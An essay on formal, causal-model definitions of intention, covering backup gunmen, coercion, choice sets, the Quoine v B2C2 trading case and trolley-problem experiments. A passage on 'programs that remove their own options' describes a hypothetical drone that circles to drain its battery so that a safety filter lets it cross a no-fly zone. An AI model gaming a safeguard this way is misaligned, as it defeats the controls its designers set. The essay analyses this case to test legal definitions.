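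Suppose the second gunman is the first gunman's younger brother. The first gunman wants the victim dead, which is worth 10 to him, and he wants his brother not to have to fire, which is worth 5. Firing costs him 1. He gets 14 if he fires and 10 if he doesn't, so he fires. It would be odd to say he intends only to spare his brother. If that were all he wanted, he could have tried to get the victim to safety.

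Ward and colleagues' own definition gives the same result, so Corollary 8 appears to be too strong. The definition uses a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make holding fire at least as good as firing. Guaranteeing only the death leaves holding fire worth 10, because the brother still fires. Guaranteeing only that the brother stays idle makes holding fire worth 5, because nobody fires and the victim lives. Guaranteeing both makes it worth 15, more than the 14 from firing. Both outcomes are therefore in the smallest set, and the gunman intends the death even though it is fixed.

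The problem is in the step from intention to causation. The proof of the corollary changes the gunman's decision and lets everything else respond, in which case the victim still dies. But Joseph Halpern's definition of an actual cause, on which the proof relies, also permits holding other variables at their actual values. The brother actually stayed idle, and with that held fixed, the victim would have lived had the gunman not fired. The shot was therefore an actual cause of the death.

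The recommendation has no effect on whether the user is asleep, whereas the brother stays idle because the gunman shoots. Holding anything the recommendation does affect at its actual value could not stop the app from recording the user as watching. The second premise is much more convincing for outcomes settled independently of the choice than for outcomes that a backup would secure if the agent chose differently.

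Heckerman and Shachter's account of causation leads to a similar distinction. It defines causes relative to a set of decisions, and a variable that does not respond to those decisions has no causes. Nothing causes the death relative to the gunman's decision alone, not even his bullet. If the modeller adds the brother's decision, the death becomes responsive, because the victim lives if neither man fires, and the two decisions together are its causes. The modeller can add this decision because the account does not require that anyone be able to carry out the decisions in the set. But adding a way to wake the user would make the watching responsive too, so the modeller still needs a reason to include one decision and leave out the other.

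### Death, or death by this shot

Another reply is to keep the second premise and redescribe the event. "The victim dies" is fixed, but "the victim dies by this gunman's shot" depends on what the gunman decides, so the clairvoyant could report the first before hearing his decision and the second only afterwards. If the gunman is an assassin paid only for his own kills, the second outcome is also what he is paid for, and he would gladly not shoot if he could somehow get that outcome without shooting. This description arguably fits the law better too, since murder requires killing someone, and the person's death alone is not enough.

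Almost any fixed outcome has a more detailed version that depends on the choice. The sun will rise tomorrow whatever the plane owner does, but it will rise on a plane with a bomb aboard only if he plants one. If modellers could always add such detail, excluding fixed outcomes would exclude almost nothing. Requiring that an intended outcome matter to the agent rules out this example, because the owner does not care what the sun rises on, but it does not settle how much detail to include in cases where the outcome does matter to the agent.

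Decision analysts consider a variable well defined if a clairvoyant could say which value it takes, a standard that Heckerman and Shachter call the clarity test. "Cardiovascular status" fails until someone defines it as, for example, the average diameter of the main coronary arteries a year from now. But "dead by noon", "dead by a bullet" and "dead by this gunman's bullet" all pass, so the test doesn't determine which of them to use.

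Describing the outcome in more detail can also do harm in other cases. In the tall building, the child's death is about as likely whichever choice the parent makes, so Ashton's definition does not treat it as implicitly aimed at. But leaving the child inside would make "death by falling" far less likely. If outcomes are described in the way that lets a court say the assassin intended his victim's death, the desperate parent also counts as having implicitly aimed at the child's death. The parent would then have to rely on having tried to save the child. That seems the better defence anyway, but the parent could no longer simply argue that the death was unavoidable.

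### A backup the agent does not know about

The best-known backup cases in philosophy come from Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In one, Black wants Jones to do something and will make him do it only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones, who doesn't know this, decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never interferes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is morally responsible although he could not have done otherwise, because what made his action unavoidable played no part in bringing it about.

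Suppose Black wants Jones to shoot someone. As far as Jones knows, the victim will live if he does not fire. The death is fixed in an accurate diagram, but it depends on Jones's choice in a diagram of his beliefs. Heckerman and Shachter define responsiveness by what the decision-maker believes, so the death is responsive for Jones. When Corollary 8 is applied to the agent's own model, as Ward and colleagues intend, it does not exclude the death either. Jones can shoot in order to kill, and his reason is the same as it would be if Black did not exist.

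The gunman who knows about his backup knows that the victim will die anyway, so he cannot have that simple reason for firing. His reason must include something that his own shot changes. If the agent's beliefs determine what is fixed, then Frankfurt's case is weaker evidence against excluding fixed outcomes than it first appears.

The cases also differ in whether the backup fixes the agent's decision. The second gunman would bring about the death but leaves the first free to fire or not. Black would bring about Jones's decision, so Jones can end up making only one decision, though he believes he has two options.

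## The choice set: alternatives, coercion and algorithms

Unlike Jones, most agents have several options. The actions or policies open to an agent at a decision form its choice set, and what the agent counts as intending can depend on which of them the modeller includes.

Ashton begins his 2021 definition of direct intent with a condition that he names "free agency": besides the action taken, there was some other action that the agent could have chosen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a similar condition in their definition of an intended *action*, which they treat separately from an intended outcome. An agent intended an action if:

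- it actually performed the action;
- its choice set contained at least two actions;
- no other action in the set had a higher expected utility.

The requirement of a second action and the requirement of highest utility rule out intention in different kinds of accident. In a case that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He thought it very unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle and would have preferred not to hit him, so he did not intend to run him over. In Donald Davidson's case, a climber could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. The requirement of highest utility does not rule out intention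 here, because letting go was the better option for him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue instead that he had no other option left by the time he let go.

The utility requirement awkwardly implies that a smoker who thinks it would be better to quit, but lights a cigarette anyway, does not intend to light it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents maximise expected utility, so their models exclude weak-willed smokers.

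None of these conditions mentions coercion. Ashton's 2021 paper mentions it in a definition of moral responsibility credited to Alex Kaiserman, which requires that the agent chose the act, "ie they were not coerced and alternatives existed". Ashton also writes that anyone who intends a result through their action is certainly morally responsible for it. This claim conflicts with his definitions if coerced people have alternatives, because they can then intend a result without being responsible for it. The 2022 journal version keeps the free-agency condition but drops the definition of responsibility. This removes the conflict but does not settle how a threat affects intent.

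### Choice sets that offer no real choice

A choice set can fall short in four ways. It may contain only one action, or several with the same effects. It may contain alternatives the agent doesn't know about, or alternatives that a threat has made ruinous.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use an epileptic seizure as an example of having only one possible action, and nobody would call a seizure intended. When a robber forces a cashier's thumb onto the till's fingerprint reader, the cashier also has no alternative, and nobody would call the press intended either.

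Suppose that someone has locked the plane owner in a room with two buttons. He must press one, and he knows that either will set off the bomb. He meets both versions of the condition because he has two actions, even though he can't prevent the explosion. If he wants the explosion, Ashton's 2021 definition implies that he intends it, because wanting a result is enough for aiming at it. With only one button, he would not intend it, since he would have no alternative. Adding a second button with the same effect should not change whether he intends the explosion. It would be better to require two actions that the agent expects to have different effects.

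It is unclear whether the choice set should include alternatives the agent doesn't know about. Suppose a cashier could lock a robber out by pressing a pedal under the counter, but nobody has told her about the pedal. Pressing it belongs in an accurate model of her situation but not in a model of her beliefs. Ashton says that foreseeability depends on the agent's own estimate, but he does not say the same of free agency. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let an agent be unsure what its actions will do. For simplicity, though, they give every model the agent considers possible the same variables and values, so the agent cannot be unsure which actions exist.

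The cashier's own list of options seems the right one for judging intention, because an option she has never heard of can't be part of her reasons. Blame may be different if she slept through the training session about the pedal. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who harms a patient after failing to read a warning, and would judge his blame by the probabilities he should have had. When judging blame, a court could similarly include options that an agent should have known about.

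### The robbed cashier

Suppose that a robber points a gun at the cashier and demands the money. Let *H* be 1 if she hands it over and 0 if she refuses. Let *T* be 1 if the robber will shoot her unless he gets the money, *M* be 1 if he gets it, and *S* be 1 if he shoots her. Losing the money costs her 5 in trouble with her employer, and being shot costs her 1,000:

$$M = H, \qquad S = T(1-M), \qquad U = -5M - 1000S.$$

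| | She hands over the money | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The robber is unarmed ($T=0$) | −5 | 0 |
| The robber will shoot ($T=1$) | −5 | −1,000 |

The gun changes one number in the table, but the cashier still has both options. She would refuse an unarmed robber, but she hands the money to an armed one because that is the better of her two options. She therefore meets all three of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's conditions and intends the handover. Under Ashton's 2021 definition, she also directly intends the robber to have the money, because she foresees that he will get it and refusing would have made that less likely. Even if she thinks the robber might be bluffing, handing over the money is still better as long as the chance of his shooting exceeds 0.5 per cent.

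Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave it to the modeller to decide whether someone who acts with a gun to his head intends the act. The act was not intended if the modeller treats it as the only feasible one, but it was intended if the modeller lets the agent choose whether to sacrifice his life. The cashier's diagram gives a reason to keep both options. The cashier can see whether the robber is armed, so an information link runs from *T* to her decision, and the same decision node has to cover both rows of the table. If the modeller deleted "refuse", the diagram could no longer represent her refusing an unarmed robber.

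Threats also depend on the victim having a choice. A robber who could move the cashier's hands himself would not need to threaten her. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on how AI systems can benefit or wrong people, points out that a threat is effective only when it involves something the victim values. One of its examples is ransomware, which locks people out of their data until they pay. Someone with no use for the data could ignore the demand.

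### Does coercion remove intent or excuse it?

English criminal law mostly treats duress as an excuse. In *R v Hasan* (2005), Lord Bingham said that duress does not ordinarily negate any ingredient of the crime but excuses what would otherwise be criminal conduct. The House of Lords held in *R v Howe* (1987) that duress is no defence to murder. That rule makes sense only if people who kill under threat can still intend to kill, because otherwise they would lack the mental element of murder and would need no defence.

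*R v Steane* (1947) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Steane, a British actor living in Germany, read the news on German radio during the war after threats to his family. The charge required an intent to assist the enemy, and the Court of Criminal Appeal quashed his conviction because the jury might have found that he acted only to save his wife and children. On a formal analysis, he intended to broadcast, since he could have refused. But he did not aim to assist the enemy, because he would have read the same bulletins even if they had been useless to Germany, as long as they satisfied the people threatening him.

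This reasoning supports the verdict without claiming that threats remove intent, but it also applies to a newsreader who read the bulletins for the salary. He too would have read useless bulletins for the same pay, and few people would want to acquit him on that ground. The threat distinguishes Steane from him, but a test based on what Steane was aiming at does not take it into account.

If the cashier were offered a bribe of 1,000 instead of being threatened with a gun, handing over the money would be worth 995 to her and refusing would be worth 0. Under the threat, the two options were worth −5 and −1,000. Handing over the money is better by 995 in both cases, and only this difference matters for deciding which option is best. Any test that compares the options only with each other therefore gives the same result for the bribed cashier and the threatened one.

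Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the consequences of an act with what they would have been in the normal and expected course of events. A threat makes them worse, and an offer makes them better. The gun lowers the value of refusing from 0 to −1,000, and the bribe raises the value of handing over the money from −5 to 995. A rational person would normally be willing to enter the bribe situation but not the robbery. Nozick thought this helps to explain why people do not regard a coerced choice as fully the victim's own, even though the victim does choose. To represent this, a modeller needs the row for an ordinary day as well as the row for the robbery, and has to decide what counts as normal. Nozick's hard case is a slave whose owner beats him every day and proposes to skip a beating in return for a favour. The proposal is an offer if "expected"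 means what usually happens and a threat if it means what morality requires.

It seems better, then, to say that the cashier intended to hand over the money and that the threat excuses her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a place for the excuse in their measure of blameworthiness. For a bad outcome, the blame attached to action $a$ rather than $a'$ is

$$\delta \times \frac{N - \max\big(c(a') - c(a),\,0\big)}{N},$$

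where $\delta$ is how much more likely $a$ makes the outcome, $c$ is the expected cost of an action to the agent, and $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and people do not usually blame him for failing to do so.

The cashier's choice determines whether the robber gets the money, so $\delta$ is 1. If being shot is the only cost that counts, refusing costs 1,000 more than complying. With $N$ at 1,100, her blame is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. With $N$ at 10,000, it is 0.9. If the robber were unarmed, it would be 1. How much the threat reduces her blame thus depends heavily on $N$, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit is somewhat subjective. They also leave the choice of which variables count as costs partly to the modeller, who must exclude the lost bribe if the corrupt cashier is to get no reduction in blame.

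### The reference set

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' 2015 test of intention compares the chosen action with every alternative in the choice set, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller pick a smaller reference set. Like Ward and colleagues, they then look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make an alternative at least as good as the chosen action.

In one of their examples, Daniel is a philanthropist who gains 1 unit of utility for every school or clinic he supports. His first programme would support five schools and four clinics, and his second would support two schools and five clinics. Each has an overhead of 1 unit, so the programmes are worth 8 and 6, and doing nothing is worth 0. He chooses the first. If the five schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would switch, but guaranteeing the four clinics would not make him switch.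 If his choice is compared with all the alternatives, he therefore counts as intending to support only the schools, which seems wrong. If it is compared only with doing nothing, he counts as intending to support both, because guaranteeing just the schools or just the clinics would not make doing nothing as good as his programme.

Sometimes an act should be compared with alternatives other than doing nothing. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent can either save George, or save Tom and Jim but ruin a nice pair of shoes. The agent saves George. If the only alternative considered is saving nobody, the agent intends only to save George. They add the morally better act, saving Tom and Jim, to the reference set, and sparing the shoes then counts as intended too. When the agent does nothing, as when a parent leaves a child in a burning building, the reference set must include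 some way of acting.

With a badly chosen reference set, an agent can count as intending nothing. Suppose that the plane owner can hide a reliable bomb in the hold or in the cabin. Either would destroy the plane, so each is worth 90 to him, and he picks the hold. If his choice is compared only with the cabin bomb, he doesn't count as intending anything, even the insurance payment, because the cabin bomb is just as good without guaranteeing any outcome. He does count as intending the payment when his choice is compared with the shopping trip, because shopping with the payment guaranteed would be worth 101.

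Putting both the shopping trip and the cabin bomb in the reference set does not help, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition uses the best action in the set. When nothing is guaranteed, that action is the cabin bomb, again with a value of 90. If even one alternative is as good as the chosen action, there is no intention under this definition. Such ties are common, since the owner could, for example, have put the same bomb an inch further to the left.

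Ward and colleagues state their results about intention relative to a particular alternative policy, which at least makes the contrast explicit. The payment explains why the owner planted a bomb rather than going shopping, but not why he chose the hold. A court is interested in the first contrast. Counting an outcome as intended whenever it explains the choice relative to *any* available alternative is too broad. Someone who goes shopping could have stayed at home and set fire to the house, and would then count as intending that the house remain standing.

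The reference set can also bring back the idea that coercion removes intent. A modeller who leaves refusal out of the cashier's set, because nobody could reasonably expect it of her, decides the moral question before applying the test. If the remaining comparison is between handing over the notes with her right hand and with her left, then under the test she intends nothing by handing them over.

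### Options that a designer chooses

Someone usually writes down an algorithm's choice set. In *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law*, Ashton (2020) describes a delivery drone that crosses a city of nine squares from the bottom left corner to the top right. It can move up, right or diagonally. The shortest route is two diagonal moves, a distance of 2.8, but it crosses a no-fly zone in the central square. The route around the zone is 3.4. The drone takes the shorter route, and Ashton concludes that it directly intended to enter the zone.

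The drone could have flown around the zone, so it had an alternative. If the designer had allowed only diagonal moves, every flight would have crossed the zone, and the designer would have had a choice but the drone would not. The drone also cannot stay on the ground, because the designer did not give it that action.

Two common ways to forbid an action to an algorithm are to remove it, which is like physical force, and to penalise it, which is like a threat. If the designer deletes the moves into the central square, the drone can't enter the zone, intentionally or otherwise. If the designer keeps those moves but adds a penalty of 0.5, the short route still has the lower total, at 3.3, so the drone flies over the zone even though it had an alternative. A penalty of 1 makes the drone go around the zone.

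Adding an option can also cause problems. Ashton remarks that an autonomous car that always minimised the chance of harm might never leave the garage. If staying there is an option, driving is never the action least likely to cause a collision. Under the 2021 definition, if the car drove, it would implicitly aim at, and therefore intend, every collision it foresaw as possible. The 2022 version drops the clause on implicit aims.

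Some algorithms choose at random, especially early in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Ashton finds it hard to see how an algorithm that acts to find out what its actions do could intend their results. It has many alternatives, but their results don't explain which one it picks. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's conditions, a random action usually isn't intended either, because some other action usually has a higher expected utility. But a program that happens to pick the best action meets all three conditions, so it counts as having intended that action only because it was lucky. It would be more accurate to ask what the policy of exploring was for. A person who rolls a die to decide whether to drop a brick off a bridge has chosen to take that risk, whatever the die shows.

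### Can a deterministic program have alternatives?

A program that doesn't choose at random faces the opposite objection:

1. Given its code and its input, a deterministic program can produce only one output.
2. An agent with only one possible action does not intend it.
3. So a deterministic program never intends anything it does.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set the issue aside in a footnote by assuming that agents always have choices. Their models suggest a better reply. In a structural causal model, the setting fixes everything that actually happens, and a background variable determines which action the agent takes, whether the agent is a human cashier or a program. The agent's alternatives are hypothetical interventions on its decision. So "possible" in the objection's second premise should refer to the options in the model, and the drone has several even if its code will always select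 the same one.

The reply admits too many alternatives. A modeller can also set a seizure to "absent" and work out what would follow, but that does not make the seizure a choice. A natural restriction is to require that the agent would have acted differently if its utilities or beliefs had been suitably different. Raising the penalty for the no-fly zone changes the drone's route, but giving an epileptic a strong reason not to have a seizure does not stop it. Philosophers who think that free will is compatible with determinism have long defended a similar account of the ability to do otherwise.

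Engineers can check this condition by changing the penalty and running the program again. A program that only looks up a stored number would fail, because it has no utilities to change. The reason for its output has to come from the person who stored the number.

### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered such a program in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with software that quoted prices automatically. According to Ashton, the software's programmer had set an extreme "deep price" nine months before the disputed trades, so that it could operate safely if the market data disappeared. A fault at Quoine then cut off the data. Quoine's system treated the prices in B2C2's orders as the market price. At that price, some customers trading on margin no longer met Quoine's requirements, so the system closed their positions by trading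 with B2C2 at about 250 times the normal rate. Quoine cancelled the trades.

Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew of the mistake. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when the programs made them. The Singapore Court of Appeal reasoned in *2020 SGCAI 2* (2020) that a deterministic program does only what its programmer set it to do, so the relevant state of mind was the programmer's. The court asked whether he had programmed the software knowing that only a mistaken party would accept such an offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake.

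According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the trial judge had looked only at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the software. The appeal court extended the relevant period to the formation of the contract, in case a programmer, or whoever was running the program, later learned of a mistake and left the program running to exploit it. In a diagram, this adds a second human decision, whether to stop the program, after the decision about what to write.

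Quoine wanted the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the trades and to ask whether they would have agreed. The court called this "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade without a final check of that kind. An influence diagram can include a decision at the moment of the trade, but nobody at either company made a decision then.

Fountain Court's *Major Judgment in Cryptocurrency Case Handed Down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges upheld Quoine's liability for reversing the trades. According to Asia Law Network, which names the programmer as Mr Boonen, B2C2 did not have actual knowledge of the mistake. The mistake was in any case about how the platform worked, not about a term of the contract. The case therefore concerns knowledge in contract law more than criminal intent, though the court's question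 about taking advantage is plainly about purpose.

It is unclear how far the approach extends. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on unilateral mistake in Singapore, distinguishes deterministic algorithms from non-deterministic ones, but whether a person chose the behaviour may matter more. A trained neural network can give the same output every time, yet its programmer may not know why it gives that output. Ashton mentions that the legal scholar Yeo has suggested courts might adapt the law of agency for systems that learn, treating the programmer as the principal and the AI as the agent.

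### Programs that remove their own options

Ashton worries that if the definition of intentional action requires an alternative, an algorithm could avoid meeting it by deliberately narrowing its future choices to one. He points out that AI systems have found unexpected ways to cheat at their tasks.

Suppose that the drone's battery lasts for a distance of 3.5, that it cannot abandon a delivery, and that it can now circle over the depot. A safety filter blocks any move by which the drone would intentionally enter the no-fly zone, unless there is no alternative. The route around the zone has a length of 3.4. If the drone first circles for a distance of 0.3, it has 3.2 left, which is too little to go around, so it must fly straight across and the filter allows it. The whole trip has a length of 3.1, which is shorter than going around. The drone need not understand the filter for this to happen,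 since training that rewards short trips would reinforce circling first once the drone had tried it by chance.

Ashton introduces ulterior intent, the intent to do something later, partly with such planning in mind. An agent has it if it is committed to acting in a certain way in some foreseeable situation and would intend the result *in that situation*. This definition doesn't cover the drone's crossing, because the drone has no alternative by the time it crosses the zone. It therefore doesn't intend the crossing then, and earlier it had no ulterior intent to cross. Ashton's definition of direct intent works better if the court applies it to the circling. The drone could have set off at once to go around the zone, which would have made the crossing less likely, and it could foresee that circling would lead it across the zone.

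Judging the whole policy gives the same answer more simply. Ward and colleagues compare policies, and at the depot the drone had at least two: circle and then cross, or go round. Going round stays in the comparison even if the drone later uses up its battery. Under a similar legal rule for people, also from *Hasan*, a defendant cannot rely on duress if he voluntarily associated with criminals and should have foreseen that they might threaten him.

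The comparison must account for what the agent could foresee. A drone that loses its charge to a freak headwind may also be left with only the central route, and it too could have followed another policy, such as carrying a spare battery. The first drone's circling is suspicious because it served no other purpose, but nobody would say the second drone set off in order to meet the wind.

It is harder to say who chose the policy. The person who chooses to join a gang is the same person who later faces the threat. A drone that runs a fixed policy may never have compared circling with going round, because the training process selected the policy before the drone's first delivery. As in *Quoine*, we have to look for a real choice at an earlier date. But B2C2's programmer could tell the court why he had set the deep price, whereas the drone's designers may not have known that circling was an option.

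## Testing intention by removing an outcome

An outcome that depends on the agent's decision, and that the agent could have avoided, may still be only a side effect. The removal test is meant to distinguish side effects from intended outcomes by checking whether the agent would choose differently if the outcome were impossible. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built their 2015 procedure around this idea. They are cognitive scientists who wanted to explain how an onlooker works out what someone meant to do, and how the answer affects whether the onlooker thinks the act permissible.

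### The procedure

After striking off the nodes that no decision can affect, Ashton restates the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Find the optimal policy, $\pi^*$.
2. Find the *best foreseen outcome*, which is the complete outcome with the largest product of utility and probability under that policy:

$$F = \arg\max_v \; U(v)\,P_{\pi^*}(v).$$

3. Starting from the last node and working back, forbid each node in turn to take the value it has in $F$, and let everything downstream respond.
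4. If the optimal policy is now different, count the forbidden value as intended.

The first two steps are the same in the original. $F$ is a single course of events and contains no backup plans. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues justify this by pointing to efficient planning algorithms, which plan only for likely states and plan again if something else happens.

For the owner with the 1.5 per cent bomb, the product is 1.35 if the bomb explodes and 0 if it doesn't, so $F$ contains the explosion. That is sensible, since he plants the bomb to make it explode. But the 2015 paper also describes foreseen outcomes as "the most likely outcome of the agent's policy", and here the most likely outcome is that the bomb doesn't explode.

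Ashton departs from the original in the third step. The original has the modeller remove nodes but does not specify what the nodes downstream of a missing one should do. Forbidding a value settles this when a node has only two values, because the node must then take the other one. When a node has three values, it is unclear which of the remaining two it should take. Suppose the insurer might pay 100, 50 or nothing, and the modeller forbids 100. If the insurer then pays 50, planting a reliable bomb is worth 40 and the owner still plants it. If the insurer pays nothing, he goes shopping. Whether the full payment counts as intended therefore depends on which value replaces 100.

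The nodes can be tested in any order, because each test starts from the unaltered diagram. The table below gives the results for the reliable bomb. The last row assumes that the modeller has given the missed shopping trip its own node.

| Forbidden value | Worth of planting | Worth of shopping | Best choice | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1 | Plant | |
| The insurer pays | −10 | 1 | Shop | Yes |
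| The passengers die | 100 | 1 | Plant | No |
| The bomb explodes | 0 | 1 | Shop | Yes |
| He misses the trip | 91 | 1 | Plant | No |

Decisions need a separate test, because forbidding the owner to plant the bomb would change his policy whatever his reasons were. Ashton counts a decision as intended if forbidding it lowers the highest expected utility the agent can achieve. Here that utility falls from 90 to 1, so the owner intended to plant the bomb.

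The procedure handles ties better than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. When the owner is choosing between the hold and the cabin, forbidding the payment makes both places worth −10, so he goes shopping instead. He therefore still counts as intending the payment. He doesn't count as intending to use the hold in particular, because forbidding the hold would leave him no worse off.

### The trolley diagrams

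Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate the test with two cases from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the *side track* case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the agent can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. They set the utility of the five people's survival at 5 and of the man's death at −1. They also subtract a small amount of utility if the agent departs from the default, which is to do nothing. If that amount is 0.1, throwing the switch has a utility of 3.9 and doing nothing has a utility of 0.

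If the trolley could not hit the man, throwing the switch would be worth 4.9 and the agent would still throw it. If the trolley were bound to hit the five anyway, throwing the switch would be worth −1.1 and the agent would not throw it. The agent therefore intends to save the five but not to hit or kill the man.

In the *loop track* case, the side track rejoins the main line ahead of the five, and the trolley will stop only if it hits the man. The diagram now has an arrow from hitting the man to sparing the five. If the trolley hit the man without killing him, the five would still be safe, so his death is not intended. If it could not hit him, it would follow the loop and kill the five. Throwing the switch would then be worth −0.1, against 0 for doing nothing, so the agent intends to hit him. This result depends on the small penalty for acting. Without it, the two choices would tie and throwing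 the switch would still be optimal.

People judge throwing the switch less permissible on the loop track than on the side track, although the same number of people die. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the intention to hit the man could explain the difference.

The agent counts as not intending to kill only because the diagram has separate nodes for hitting the man and for his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make this point about their own definition, and it also applies to the removal test. If a single node covers both, ruling out the death also rules out the hit, so the trolley rolls on and the death counts as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single node suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

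The 2015 paper adds a case called the *side-side track*. One person is on the main track and five are on the side track. The first switch diverts the trolley onto the side track, and a second can divert it from there onto an empty one. The best policy is to throw both switches, which reduces utility by 0.2 and kills nobody. If the one person were bound to be hit anyway, the agent would throw neither switch. If the five were bound to be hit anyway, the agent would throw only the first. Saving the one and saving the five are therefore both intended, and so is throwing the second switch. An onlooker who considered only the first throw would miss these intentions, because that throw sends the trolley away from one person and towards five.

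### How well the procedure predicts people's judgements

An onlooker usually doesn't know the agent's utilities. To model this, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues generated many possible agents, most of whom valued everyone's life and a few of whom wanted some or all of the people dead. Their program computed each agent's intention and discarded the agents who would have acted differently from the one in the story. The predicted judgement of intention was the proportion of the remaining agents who intended to kill. To predict whether people would find the act permissible, the model combined this proportion, weighted 0.8, with the difference between lives saved and lives lost, weighted 0.2.

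The experiment had 100 participants, recruited online. They read stories in which a man named Hank threw the switch in the side track case. Each track held either Hank's brother or one, two or five strangers, in 11 combinations. Participants said whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to show whether they thought he valued all lives equally or only those of loved ones.

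In every combination, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted in order to save people than in order to kill them. They were most likely to say he intended to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers, or 0.95 in a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five.

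The fit is impressive, but it provides little evidence about the removal test. All 11 stories have the same causal structure, and hitting the people on the side track never helps to save anyone else. Their deaths therefore count as intended only if Hank wanted them dead. A model that inferred what Hank wanted without the removal test might have fit nearly as well.

Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, reports three larger studies.

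| Study | Participants | Scenarios | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers or a brother on the tracks; the agent throws the switch or does not | 202 | 22 | 0.97 |
| The side-side track, with a second switch that may be broken | 198 | 16 | 0.96 |
| The owner of a train company, in some cases with valuable equipment on a track | 245 | 30 | 0.93 |

In the second study, the chance that the second switch was broken was 0, 40, 90 or 100 per cent, and participants also judged whether the agent meant to throw it. This is a better test of the idea that intentions cover a whole plan. Participants generally judged inaction more leniently than throwing the switch. But when the second switch was certain to work, so that the agent could have saved everyone, they judged inaction extremely harshly.

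In the third study, the equipment would cost the company over 20 million dollars to replace, and participants also judged whether the owner acted in order to save or destroy it. When he saved one person and the equipment by sending the trolley towards five people, participants mostly inferred that he intended to save the equipment. They didn't think he intended to save the one person or to kill the five.

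Across all three studies, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with people's judgements, using four adjustable parameters. Kleiman-Weiner compared the model with a statistical one that predicted each answer from features of the story, such as the number of people on each track. He repeatedly fitted both models to half of the data and tested them on the other half. On the new data, his model averaged a correlation of 0.94, while the statistical model, which had 96 parameters, averaged 0.71. This is good evidence that people's judgements of intention, values and permissibility are related in roughly the way he proposes.

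None of these studies includes the loop track, where the removal test separates hitting the man from killing him. The thesis cites an experiment by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, who found that people judged the agent's act more intentional on the loop track than on the side track. This result matches the model's prediction about the hitting, but it doesn't show that people regard the death as unintended.

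### Two insurance policies

Suppose that the plane owner has two insurance policies, each of which will pay 100 if the plane explodes:

$$U = 100\,I_1 + 100\,I_2 - 10\,K + (1-B).$$

Planting a reliable bomb is now worth 190. If the first insurer could not pay, planting it would still be worth 90, far more than the 1 from shopping, so the owner would still plant it. The same is true if only the second insurer could not pay. Ashton's version therefore counts neither payment as intended. It still counts the explosion as intended, because neither insurer would pay without one, so the owner has an intended means but no intended end.

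Ashton reports this failure himself, adapting an example by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner in which a man bombs a lunch because he wants both of the people there dead. The problem arises whenever either of two reasons would be enough on its own to justify the act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also give a variant of the side track case in which the man on the side track is about to blow up ten other people. If each life is worth 1, throwing the switch is worth 13.9. It would be worth 4.9 if the man survived to set off his bomb, and 8.9 if the five could not be saved. The agent would throw the switch in either case, so under Ashton's version the agent intends neither to kill the man nor to save the five.

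The original definition may avoid this problem, because it removes sets of nodes. Removing both payments leaves planting worth −10, so the owner goes shopping, while removing either one alone does not change his choice. The two payments are therefore a minimal set that changes the policy, if "minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would be enough. If it means that no set with fewer nodes would be enough, the pair does not qualify, because removing the explosion alone changes the policy.

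Even on the better reading, the original definition doesn't quite match its use in the side track case, where the five not being hit, the five surviving and the resulting utility are all treated as intended. Removing any one of these would change the policy, so the three together are not a minimal set. The simplest remedy is to count a node as intended if it belongs to *any* minimal set. Both insurance payments and the explosion then count as intended. The deaths do not, because removing them only makes planting the bomb more attractive, so they are never needed to change the owner's mind.

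Kleiman-Weiner's thesis defends the use of sets because people usually have several reasons for what they do. In his third study, for example, some stories put both five people and the equipment in the trolley's path, with one man on the side track. In the fitted model, an owner who cares about his equipment values it as much as ten lives, so either the people or the equipment would be reason enough to throw the switch. The thesis also changes the definition so that the modeller may fix nodes instead of removing them. Guaranteeing a payment, for instance, is a different test from forbidding it, though the test still needs a set when there are two insurance policies.

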